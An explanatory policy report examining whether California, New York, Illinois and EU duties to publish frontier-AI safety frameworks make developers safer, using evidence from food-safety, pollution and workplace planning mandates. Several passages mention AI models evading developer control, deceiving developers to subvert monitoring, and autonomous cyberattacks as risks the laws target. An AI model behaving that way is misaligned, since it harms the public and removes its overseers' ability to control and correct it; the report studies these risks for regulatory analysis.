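# Do mandatory written risk-management plans make AI developers safer?

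## What must AI developers write down, and what would count as a safety outcome?

A frontier AI framework is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks by itself, or escaping its developer's control. Most frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and promise tighter security around any model that reaches it.

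AI developers' risk-management plans began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks of their own. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes comparable duties. Evidence that developers comply with these duties would not by itself show that the duties make anyone safer.

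### How the promise became a duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broad bill on catastrophic harm from frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Its recommendations led to SB 53, which became law. Legislative staff described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", using transparency to promote safety. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar shift in other states, where bills written after the SB 1047 controversy relied more on transparency and less on liability.

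Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the act's findings, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but said some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes much of the law as codifying what large companies already claimed to do. This makes the law's effect harder to measure. If a company would have written the same framework anyway, the law changes only its legal liability, so any effect on its conduct has to come from that liability.

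### What California requires

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text of the act in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must write a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

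Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that was already public in much the same form.

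The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. It must cover how the developer sets and tests its thresholds, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover internal governance, the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, the adoption of national and industry standards, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The developer must explain when it will revise the framework. Finally, the framework must address internal deployment, meaning the developer's use of a model inside the company, including before any public release, and the possibility that the model gets around the company's oversight during that use.

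The verbs in the statute matter more than the list. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Since the start of 2026, a developer that departs from its framework breaks California law as well as its own promise. It must review the framework at least once a year. It can make material changes without anyone's approval, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

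When a large developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to third parties, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Internal deployment alone does not trigger this duty, but the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

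Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
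- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur before anyone has come to harm, a limit that mattered when AI hacking incidents came to light in 2026.

A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it keeps the original for five years and describes what it removed, as far as those concerns allow. The act protects staff who work on these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which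 may reach $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions and ten topics almost word for word, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. New York also puts an office inside its Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, in charge of the law. That office can write further rules and may consider requiring developers to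 send it their frameworks.

Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor each year who has no financial stake in the company, and may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Such an audit can show that a company followed its plan, which doesn't establish that the plan was good enough.

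*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises the industry, describes the three statutes as a single template. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a longer study by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the statutes and finds that all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The framework requirement is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which providers can sign voluntarily to show compliance with those duties. A provider that declines to sign must still show compliance with the Act by other means.

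| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025 |
| Who must have one | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk; no revenue floor |
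| Publication | Full framework, with redactions | Same | Same | Framework to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Review | Yearly; changes and reasons public within 30 days | Same | Same | Yearly assessment |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Outside check | Framework describes use of third parties | Same | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | External model evaluation, with exceptions |
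| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | European Commission, from 2 August 2026; up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Text | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | European Commission |

From 1 January 2027, before its framework requirement takes effect, Illinois will require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model there. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts rather than safety.

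### A plan without a required level of safety

None of the three state laws sets a level of safety that a plan must reach. A developer must have thresholds but decides where they lie, and it must describe its safeguards, but the laws set no minimum strength for them. As the laws are written, a developer could meet the framework duty by setting its thresholds high, choosing modest safeguards, publishing all this candidly and keeping to it. California's legislators wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but that phrase is in the act's statements of intent and no penalty attaches to it.

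The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban. The EU Code goes somewhat further than the state laws, since signatories must define criteria for acceptable risk and must not proceed when a model fails them. Developers write these criteria themselves, although they must justify them to the regulator.

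Scholars of regulation call this approach management-based regulation. It requires an organisation to analyse its own risks and plan for them, without prescribing a technology or a result. Lawmakers imposed formal planning, which means setting down goals, analysis and actions in writing through a regular procedure. They could instead have prescribed a technology, for instance by ordering developers to remove certain virology papers from training data, or a result, such as a ceiling on how often a model may give usable help to someone who asks for a pathogen recipe. AI developers have to plan under high environmental uncertainty, which in management research means that an organisation finds it hard to predict changes in its markets, rivals and technology.

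### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has passed no law that replaces the state acts. On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. For a year the administration has sought pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the administration's main instruments: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a legislative framework from the White House in March, and a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The executive order led several states to narrow or withdraw legislation but did not stop California, New York or Illinois, according to GW Regulatory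 Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

The most likely federal replacement would still require developers to write plans. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require frontier developers to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent bodies (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own substantive duties in these areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the bill to displace only less strict state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes.

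### Four levels at which a law can have an effect

A safety outcome is a change in harm or in the chance of harm, not a change in documents or procedures. Several steps lie between a statute and a safety outcome. Evidence about an early step is weak evidence about a later one, so it helps to separate four levels.

Changes in documents are the easiest to observe. If a developer's framework had no passage on internal deployment in 2025 but had one in 2026, anyone could confirm the change by comparing the two versions. SB 53 would be a plausible cause, because it requires such a passage.

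Practices are what people in the company do. A developer changes its practice if, for example, it starts running its dangerous-capability tests before engineers use a new model internally, rather than only before public release. Outsiders seldom see such changes directly, so they depend on the company's own reports, on staff who speak out and, in Illinois from 2028, on auditors. Symbolic compliance is when a company meets its legal duty with documents and offices that leave the underlying work unchanged.

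Leading indicators are measurable events or practices, such as near misses or test results, that give evidence about harms too rare to count. One example is the share of attempts in which expert testers get a model to give weapons advice that its safeguards should block. A fall in that share from one release to the next would suggest a lower chance of catastrophe, provided the testers tried equally hard each time and their attempts resembled those of real attackers. Both conditions can fail, so an indicator is weaker evidence than a count of harms.

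The fourth level is harm itself, such as people hurt or property lost in a cyberattack that an AI model carried out. Preventing such harm is the ultimate purpose of the laws, but their effect on catastrophes is almost impossible to measure. If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were 2 per cent and a law halved it to 1 per cent, that would be an enormous success. Yet the chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years would be about 90 per cent with the law and about 82 per cent without it. A decade without a catastrophe would be likely either way, and it would take centuries to tell from the number of catastrophes alone whether the law had reduced the risk. Smaller harms are more frequent and easier to count, but a law could reduce them without reducing the largest risks.

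The state laws will supply most evidence at the first level. Frameworks are public, and so are the summaries of test results that accompany new models, which provide some evidence at the third level. The incident reports could have recorded many near misses, but three of the four reportable events require that harm has already happened. The public will see only anonymised totals from these reports, which California's emergency office must publish yearly from 1 January 2027.

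Comparisons between companies can also be distorted by selection effects. Developers that wrote careful frameworks before any law required them may already have been more cautious, so a lower rate of incidents among them could be due entirely to that caution rather than to their plans.

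## How could a written plan make an organisation safer, and how could it fail?

When legislators require a plan but set no level of safety, they rely on the planning itself to change what a company does. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain when relying on planning is reasonable, why a government might prefer a planning duty to an ordinary safety rule, and why a company might meet the duty without becoming any safer.

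### Why a regulator would ask for a plan

Coglianese and Lazer divide an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output. A regulator that requires a particular technology intervenes at the acting stage, and one that requires a particular result intervenes at the output stage. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage.

To prescribe a technology well, a regulator must know what works in nearly every firm, which is realistic only if firms are alike and their methods change slowly. To require a result instead, it must be able to measure that result cheaply. Both approaches work poorly where firms differ and results are hard to observe, and Coglianese and Lazer find a strong case for requiring plans in those conditions. Firms usually understand their own processes better than any inspector does, so the regulator makes them do the analysis.

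Food safety is one of the main examples. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at, touching and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which can't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. A single prescribed process wouldn't suit every plant either, because their products range from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore adopted a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Each plant must find the points in its process where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any breach.

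Frontier AI fits one half of this description very well, because catastrophes are much too rare to measure performance by. It fits the other half, a varied sector, less neatly, because only a few companies train models above California's computing threshold and they use broadly similar methods. But Coglianese and Lazer also count a sector as varied if its technology changes over time, which AI's clearly does.

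### Why the firm's own interests matter

A firm has to pay for planning before it knows what the plan will recommend. In Coglianese and Lazer's simple model, *C* is the cost of planning and *M* is the firm's net gain from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. Without regulation, the firm plans if the expected value of *M* is greater than *C*, and then carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

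The regulator can change both decisions with penalties. Suppose the firm expects a penalty *P1* if it doesn't plan, and *P2* if it plans and then does nothing. It will now plan at an expected loss, provided the loss is smaller than *P1*, and carry out a plan that costs it money, provided the cost is smaller than *P2*. What the regulator has to enforce depends on where the firm's interests already lie:

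| Does planning look worthwhile to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing; voluntary guidelines are enough |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough oversight of planning to stop firms hiding what they find |
| No | No | Both |

Massachusetts based a law on the second row. It required firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to follow their plans. About 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey nevertheless reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The model predicts this when firms discover savings they had never looked for, although some might have made the changes anyway.

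Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the last row is probably the most common, and it is much harder to regulate. The government must judge whether the firm's analysis was honest and whether the firm followed through, even though it required a plan because it knew less than the firm. A planning mandate is therefore most promising where the firm's interests partly match the public's, because the regulator then needs less expertise of its own.

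Suppose an AI developer's framework includes this rule: once a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, nobody inside or outside the company may use it until the developer has upgraded its security. The upgrade serves the company's interests as well as the public's fairly well, because the model's weights are a valuable commercial asset as well as a dangerous tool in a thief's hands. But the company has much less interest than the public in keeping the model out of use until the upgrade is done. California's maximum fine for a violation is less than a day's revenue for any company large enough to face it. If waiting is expensive, the fine alone won't make the company follow its rule, and it would also have to fear bad publicity, lost customers or lawsuits.

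### How a plan could reduce risk

Planning may turn up hazards that nobody had looked for. Looking costs money and often brings the organisation little benefit, so managers can reasonably leave a risk unexamined until a law makes them examine it. To write the hacking rule, the developer has to decide what a well-defended network is, build a test and ask who could steal the model. That last question might reveal, for example, that a contractor's account still has access to the weights. But a mandate does not guarantee that the search will be competent or serious. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 of those plants, the hazard analysis was incomplete, according to the government audit that Coglianese and Lazer cite.

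A developer that sets a threshold in advance can decide what to do before it is under pressure to decide badly. When it writes the hacking rule, it has no finished model waiting for release, and no rival has just launched one. Later, a manager who wants to go ahead must break or rewrite a published commitment, which is harder than concluding in a meeting that the risk seems acceptable. HACCP's limits work in the same way. A plant that breaches one must find the cause, correct it and keep any contaminated product off the market.

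A threshold in a plan reduces risk only if it matches the danger and is hard to move. Under federal guidance, fish processors that depart from the recommended limits must show scientifically that their own are adequate. An AI developer has much less evidence to work with, because a model's success on a simulated network is only a rough guide to what it could do to a real one. Moving the threshold is also easy in California, where a developer could raise it, start using the model and publish its reasons afterwards.

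The rule may also help worried employees. A security engineer who objects to a launch only has to point out that the model passed the test and the upgrade isn't finished, rather than persuade her managers that this particular model is dangerous. Anyone who wants an exception has to argue for it. This works only if she knows the test results, can reach someone who can stop the launch, and keeps her job afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of HACCP who warned that firms have little reason not to falsify their records if employees who know what happened aren't protected. California's whistleblower protections should make falsification less likely at AI developers.

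Publishing a plan lets outsiders hold the company to it. Massachusetts gave up this advantage by treating its toxics plans as confidential. Outsiders also need to see how the company behaves and to know enough to judge the plan. American food inspectors had difficulty with both in the first years of HACCP. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and on about half of its visits the product line it had chosen wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was well designed. To judge whether a developer kept the hacking rule, an outsider would need the test results, the date when staff first used the model and a description of the security upgrade. The developer has good reasons to keep that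 description secret.

Finally, companies can learn from each other. One developer may invent a better test of hacking ability, and its rivals can adopt it if the published framework describes it fully enough. They also need a reason to prefer the stricter practice. Without one, a developer that had planned to stop using a model at a 50 per cent success rate might relax its rule after reading that its main competitor stops at 80 per cent.

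### How a plan could fail, or do harm

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea of symbolic compliance by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. The statutes were vague, so employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures to show that they were complying. In time judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked. An AI company could respond to the hacking rule similarly, by appointing a security committee, writing a procedure and obtaining a certificate without changing who had access to the weights. It would still pass a checklist audit. Such a committee might still be useful, since its members may take the job more seriously than the managers who appointed them.

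Some plans fail even though their writers were sincere. Lee Clarke, also a sociologist, used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure the public, and often the planners themselves, but are unworkable. They tend to concern disasters the organisation has little or no experience of, so nothing has yet tested their assumptions. The hacking rule would become a fantasy document if it promised that, within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, the company would be secure enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Perhaps nobody at the company knows how to do that, and the promise could stay in the framework for years before the company had to try.

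A plan that merely fails leaves the danger where it was. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, argue that written plans can increase it. They use the term "enabling device" for a document that lets work begin by getting it past some organisational obstacle, such as a requirement in a contract. A risk assessment can do this by encouraging people to believe that they have managed a risk when they haven't. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, documents that become highly symbolic in this role have four effects:

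- they become more speculative than functional;
- they make assumptions seem more real by giving them a visible form;
- they meet people's need to solve a problem without requiring them to solve it;
- they become the thing that people manage, in place of the problem itself.

In the hacking example, the enabling device is the form that certifies the security upgrade. Before the company had this rule, an uneasy manager might have held the model back for another month. Now she approves it once the form is signed. If the upgrade was poor, the company starts using a dangerous model sooner than it would have without the rule.

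Hutchinson and colleagues' paper is theoretical. It offers a concept and a set of proposed mechanisms, but does not estimate how often documents have these effects or compare workplaces with more and less paperwork. It gives good reason to take the possibility of harm seriously, but no reason to think harm is the usual result.

Paperwork can also take up the time of people who would otherwise be reducing the risk. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work (activities whose main purpose is to manage safety) from the safety of work (the prevention of injury). They argue that because the safety of work is so hard to demonstrate, evidence of safety work takes its place. They still see safety work as useful, because an organisation that did none could not convince others that it was doing enough, and so could not carry on its main business.

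Whether safety work also displaces safety depends on who does the paperwork. If the only engineers who understand both the model and the company's network spend a month documenting the upgrade for an auditor, they have a month less to work on it. If the company hires someone else to write the documents, it may lose very little. *Artefacts of risk management*, from the London School of Economics' *Risk & Regulation*, leaves open the related question of when the need to account for risk management distracts people from doing it. The evidence from industry is suggestive at best. RMIT's *Decluttering Safety*, an Australian position paper, points out that construction had 9 per cent of the country's workers but 23 per cent of its work-related deaths in 2023, despite widespread safety management systems. But construction is dangerous work, and its share of deaths might have been higher without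 those systems.

A written plan can also fail to improve safety if the requirements for it are too vague. Coglianese and Lazer argue that inspectors can't consistently enforce loose criteria for a plan, but that overly tight ones take away the flexibility that made planning attractive to firms. Massachusetts asked firms to evaluate "appropriate" technologies. The federal rule on chemical accidents, by contrast, lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial start-up to equipment inspections.

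AI developers face a similar choice when they write their own commitments. A vague promise, such as applying "appropriate security" to models with "advanced" hacking ability, is much harder to break than a specific one, such as ensuring that no single employee can copy the weights of a model that succeeds in 10 out of 20 attempts on a named test. A legal duty to comply gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer the vague promise, so the duty that makes a framework binding could also make it less specific. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" encourages more specific commitments, but its effect will depend largely on how much detail the state's new office demands.

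A duty to act on what testing reveals can also discourage testing. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm believes there is a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover an improvement worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover something that benefits only the public, and on which the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million, the expected result becomes a loss of $100,000. The firm then has a reason not to plan, or to hide what it finds if it does.

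A law can require developers to test their models, as the AI laws in effect do, but it is harder to make them test thoroughly. Suppose the hacking threshold is 10 successes in 20 attempts. A model might succeed 4 times with basic tools and 12 times with better tools and more time. The developer could run only the test with basic tools, report the score truthfully and carry on using the model. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the regulator must be able to check the planning process as well as the written plan, through penalties for false data, protection for whistleblowers and some independent measurement.

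### Is planning the right kind of rule for AI?

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that requiring companies to manage their own risks suits AI better than fixed rules do. They compare a fixed rule to a roadside guardrail, which works only if the regulator knows where the road runs, and say AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for that. For example, a model banned from using race as a variable can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes. They would instead keep AI on a leash by requiring each company to identify the ways its system could fail, put safeguards in place, and check and revise them throughout the system's life.

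Coglianese and Crum give the example of the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. This is a guess about one accident, but it illustrates the kind of gap that planning could expose. They also point to measured improvements in other industries, while stressing that success is never guaranteed. They warn that companies may "go through the motions" without continuing oversight, so some form of auditing is necessary. They would consider having the regulator approve the plan for riskier systems.

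The most serious reply comes from Coglianese's own earlier work. He and Lazer observed that the conditions that make it hard for a government to set standards may also make it hard to recognise good management. A regulator that can't say how much hacking ability is dangerous, or how much security is enough, is badly placed to judge a company's answers to the same questions. Hiring auditors doesn't remove the difficulty, and auditors whose clients pay them have some incentive to be lenient. A plan also depends on the developer restraining its model, which a developer racing its rivals may not want to do, and may be unable to do if the model can evade its control.

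This reply is strongest for catastrophic risks. Coglianese and Crum draw their main examples from cars, social media and software that classifies people or images, where failures are common enough for companies and regulators to learn which precautions work. Nobody can learn this from catastrophes that haven't happened. But the reply doesn't make a good case for replacing plans with fixed rules, because a regulator that can't judge a company's hacking threshold would struggle to set a better one. It supports adding fixed rules where the right precaution is already clear, which Coglianese and Crum accept. For instance, a regulator could require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, and let the developer decide when a model's hacking ability calls for more precautions.

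## Did mandatory plans reduce pollution, injuries and illness?

Pollution and workplace injuries are common enough to count, so researchers can test whether planning mandates reduce them. But they can't observe what would have happened without the law at the plants that had to plan.

Comparing places under stricter rules with places under looser ones can greatly overstate what the rules achieved. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) gives the example of the Clean Air Act, which imposed stricter rules on American counties with dirty air. Sulphur dioxide fell faster in those counties than elsewhere. But when the economist Michael Greenstone adjusted for other differences between the counties, such as income and employment, he could attribute only a small decrease to the rules, generally too small to distinguish from chance.

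### Toxic chemicals in 14 states

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. Each manufacturing plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tracked just over 31,000 plants to test whether those required to plan improved more than those in states without such laws.

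Suppose plants in a state that requires plans cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 60, while similar plants elsewhere went from 100 to 75 in the same years. The 25-tonne fall elsewhere is an estimate of what would have happened without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining 15 tonnes. The plants have to be alike in the ways that affect pollution. If one state has bigger plants, for example, the researcher must compare plants of the same size.

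Bennear found that plants under the planning laws reduced the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to carry out source reduction, changing a process so that it creates less waste rather than treating the waste afterwards. The second finding makes the first more convincing, because a review of production processes is the kind of exercise that would lead a plant to source reduction.

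A compulsory law is also a better test than a voluntary scheme. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes research on pulp and paper mills, led by Robert Kagan, which found managers ranging from "true believers" in environmental protection to "laggards" who resisted even their legal duties. A voluntary scheme would attract mostly the true believers, and the state laws reduced this selection effect by covering the laggards too. But the laws weren't randomly assigned to states, and legislatures may have acted where voters and regulators were already pressing industry to clean up. Comparing changes over time accounts for fixed differences between states, but not for pollution that was already falling faster in the states that passed the laws.

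A more awkward problem is that the plants supplied the pollution figures themselves. They reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database, but had to report a chemical only if they handled more than a threshold amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, a plant that goes from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 can stop reporting, and its recorded releases of that chemical fall to zero although it has barely changed. A companion analysis of Massachusetts attributed up to 40 per cent of the state's apparent decline in releases to this effect, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's report to the US Environmental Protection Agency on the project that produced Bennear's study.

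That figure is one state's total decline. Bennear's comparison between states would exaggerate the benefit only if plants in the planning states fell below the reporting thresholds more often than plants elsewhere. They may have, because a plant just below the threshold avoids both the report and the plan in places where the planning duty also starts at a threshold. Bennear also examined whether plants under the planning laws reported fewer chemicals, which is one way to look for this behaviour.

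Planning could also distort the figures in the other direction. A plant that starts measuring its leaks properly may report more pollution in a year when it actually releases less. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of state pollution-prevention plans, better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them.

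Pounds released also measure harm only indirectly. Bennear and Coglianese explain that a toxic chemical's effect on health depends on where it goes, who breathes or drinks it, and how old and healthy those people are. A plant could cut its total by using less of a mild solvent while its releases of a carcinogen stayed the same. Even so, a fall in pounds released is a physical change, not just a change in documents.

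Coglianese and Nash reviewed four empirical studies of management-based approaches to the environment. They concluded that such approaches can improve environmental performance and deserve wider use, but doubted that the gains were large or reliable enough to make these approaches the main way society protects the environment.

### Workplace safety plans in California

California has required a written safety plan from every employer since July 1991. Employers must "establish, implement, and maintain" an effective Injury and Illness Prevention Program, wording that resembles SB 53's. The regulation lists specific duties, including looking for hazards, correcting them, investigating injuries and training workers. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, enforces the regulation, and its inspectors are supposed to check the program on almost every visit.

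*An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), carried out for RAND, a research organisation, was the first evaluation of the rule. When inspectors cited an employer for failing in the specific duties, that employer's injuries fell by more than 20 per cent in the next two years. Injuries did not fall measurably when the citation was only for having no written programme. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that inspectors cited employers for failing in the specific duties in only about 5 per cent of inspections. In another 20 per cent, they cited only the missing document, for which the fine was $150.

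Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) describe their method in a preliminary draft of *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*. They looked only at workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected, because nobody knew whether the others were complying. They left out construction and farming, where the data were poor. They calculated the change in each workplace's injury rate from before to after the inspection, then compared employers that received a given type of citation with other inspected employers. They adjusted for industry, year, penalties and the reason for the inspection. They analysed inspections that followed an accident separately, because a serious accident may frighten an employer into improving even without an inspection.

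The draft's main sample was 475 workplaces whose inspections did not follow an accident. Among these, a citation for the specific duties was associated with a fall of about 20 per cent in the injury rate (0.22 in its logarithm). The *p*-value was 0.07, so if such citations had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. The estimate and *p*-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly a 37 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. The best estimate is therefore a substantial benefit, but the data don't quite rule out no benefit.

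Other results in the draft are mixed. Citations for poor training were associated with the largest improvement in this sample, about 36 per cent, though that estimate was also uncertain (*p* = 0.08). Among 441 workplaces inspected after accidents, the fall that followed a citation for any of the specific duties was only half as large on a logarithmic scale and could easily have been due to chance. A second data set, built from injury reports to the state's workers' compensation system, showed no effect of any kind. Officials thought that employers and insurers failed to file about a quarter of the required reports, so missing data may have hidden a real effect. The first result may also have been partly due to chance.

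The biggest problem with the 20 per cent figure may be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually bad years to be followed by better ones. In two of the three data sets, employers cited for the specific duties tended to have worse safety records before the inspection than other employers, so some of these workplaces would probably have improved without an inspector. The controls listed in the draft for this test do not include the earlier rate.

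### What did the missing document matter?

The citations for lacking a written programme come closest to testing the effect of the document alone. Follow-up inspections found that over 90 per cent of cited employers had complied, so most of these employers presumably wrote or bought a plan. Their injury rates rose slightly relative to those at other inspected workplaces, but chance could easily explain the rise. The 95 per cent range runs from about a 10 per cent fall to a 50 per cent rise, which makes a large benefit unlikely. A small benefit is still possible, especially if employers with a new programme also became better at recording injuries.

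One likely reason the written programme did so little is that, according to inspectors interviewed by the researchers, employers could buy one ready-made from a vendor and give it little or no thought. Employers without a programme had better injury records beforehand than employers that met the rule in full, but this probably reflects under-reporting, because most of them were very small and small firms tend to report fewer of their injuries. Inspectors who found no written programme cited an average of 5.6 violations in total, compared with 2.3 in other inspections. A missing programme was therefore a sign of a poorly run workplace, but writing one was not enough to fix the workplace's problems.

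The 20 per cent figure estimates what happens when an inspector finds a specific failure and makes the employer fix it. None of this evidence measures the effect of the mandate as a whole. Employers that trained their workers properly because the law required it, and were never cited, were in the comparison group, so the study couldn't count any injuries they prevented. In the sectors that RAND examined, inspectors cited the specific duties at only about 125 workplaces a year. The draft estimates that this directly prevented between 36 and 120 injuries a year at those workplaces, depending on how many people an average workplace employed. The wider benefit could be many times larger if thousands of other employers carried out the same duties without being cited.

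But the law seems to have had little influence on employers before an inspector arrived. Cal/OSHA visited 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year. Among employers receiving their first inspection, the share with a written programme was no higher in 2005 than a decade earlier. Many had apparently never heard of the rule or saw little risk in ignoring it. Once inspectors had cited an employer, they were much less likely to find the written programme missing again.

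John Mendeloff, who led the study, called the safety effects "real, but not very large" and thought they were small mainly because inspectors often checked only the written plan. Agency policy encouraged this. Inspectors were not supposed to cite failures to carry out specific duties unless one of those failures was serious, so a long search might produce nothing to cite. A long search would also reduce the number of inspections they completed, an important measure of their productivity.

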